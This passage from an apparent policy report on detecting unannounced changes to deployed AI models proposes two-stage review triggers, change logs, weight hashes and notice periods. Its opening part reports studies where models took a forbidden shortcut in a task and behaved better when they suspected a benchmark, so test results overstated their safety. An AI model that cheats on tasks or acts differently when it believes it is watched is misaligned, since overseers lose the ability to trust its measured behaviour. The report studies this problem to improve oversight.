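*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how this could distort a comparison of two versions. The experiment used a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. When the prompt didn't mention a test, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark, the rates were 53% and 7%. The newer version therefore appeared to improve by 23 percentage points without the mention and 46 with it. The experiment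 was small, took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Models that suspect they are being tested also do not always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Mentioning that a task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating its purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

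The general tests for differences are less exposed to this problem, because a model is unlikely to identify the letter "x" as a safety test. Behavioural tests should use prompts that resemble real requests as closely as possible. Developers can also compare versions on samples of real conversations, which outsiders rarely have.

### Whether measured behaviour could trigger a review

A detected difference is not necessarily harmful. Chauvin and colleagues found one change that altered the visible tokens but not their probabilities, which was probably a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. Gao and colleagues found that the measured distance between two services was only moderately related to the gap in their programming scores. With enough samples, an auditor could detect almost any update, so a rule requiring a full review after every detectable difference would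 require one after almost every update.

A workable rule would have two stages. An inexpensive test for differences would run all the time, and if it detected one, it would trigger the short behavioural test suggested earlier for GPT-4o and Grok. A full review would follow only if the rate of a listed kind of bad answer had risen by more than a set amount, such as one percentage point.

The rule should also make the developer show that any increase is below that limit. If the developer only had to report that it found no significant increase, it could pass by running a test too small to detect one. A test with 100 answers per version would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. Drug makers must meet a similar requirement in comparability testing.

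Such a trigger would work for common faults like flattery, but not for rare ones or for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. It could therefore supplement a duty to declare changes, but not replace it.

### Version names, logs, hashes and notice

If providers disclosed changes, much of this detection work would be unnecessary. The simplest form of disclosure is a fixed version name, which lets a customer keep using the same model until ready to switch. Most companies that sell access to models for use in software offer these. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in one such version, OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", between June and December 2025. But they found one suspected change in the GPT-4o service on Microsoft's Azure, so a model's name may be a less reliable sign that it is unchanged when another company runs it. People who use a chat product usually get the developer's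 current default version.

A version name also covers only what the provider chooses to include. Faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected customers who had not changed models. A change log could fill this gap if it covered serving software, system prompts and filters as well as models. Current logs are less complete, and both OpenAI's release notes and xAI's published prompts have had gaps. Anthropic's status page listed the dates of the faults and the models affected, but only after users had complained for weeks.

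A weight hash is a short code calculated from the file containing a model's weights. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code, so a regulator could record the hash at the first review and ask for it again later. Anyone can already calculate the hash of an open model, because its weights are published. For a closed model, an inspector would have to calculate the hash on the developer's computers or trust the developer's figure.

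The hash would not have revealed Anthropic's faults. In 2024, the company's Jason Clinton answered similar complaints by explaining that every server loads the same unchanging model file (quoted in Willison, 2024). If that was still true in 2025, the faults would not have changed the hash. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the service is using that file to answer customers. Cryptographic proofs could show this, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

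A hash would reveal three of the five example changes: the later checkpoint, the reinforcement-learning stage and the successor under the old name. It would reveal the insurer's fine-tune only if the insurer had to disclose the hash of its own version, including any adapter. It would not reveal the prompt edit. Customers who use the model through their own software would also miss the edit, however carefully they tested, because the new sentence applies only to the developer's chat product. A log of the instructions the model receives would show the edit immediately.

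Notice periods mainly help customers, such as the vendor of the hiring tool, who need to test a replacement while the old version is still available. The overlap between versions matters more than the length of the notice, because comparing 2,300 answers from each version takes hours, but fixing software that depends on the old version's behavior can take weeks. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months in 2023, and researchers could no longer reproduce results once a version was removed. Regulators should therefore require developers to keep a reviewed version available for testing after they stop selling it.
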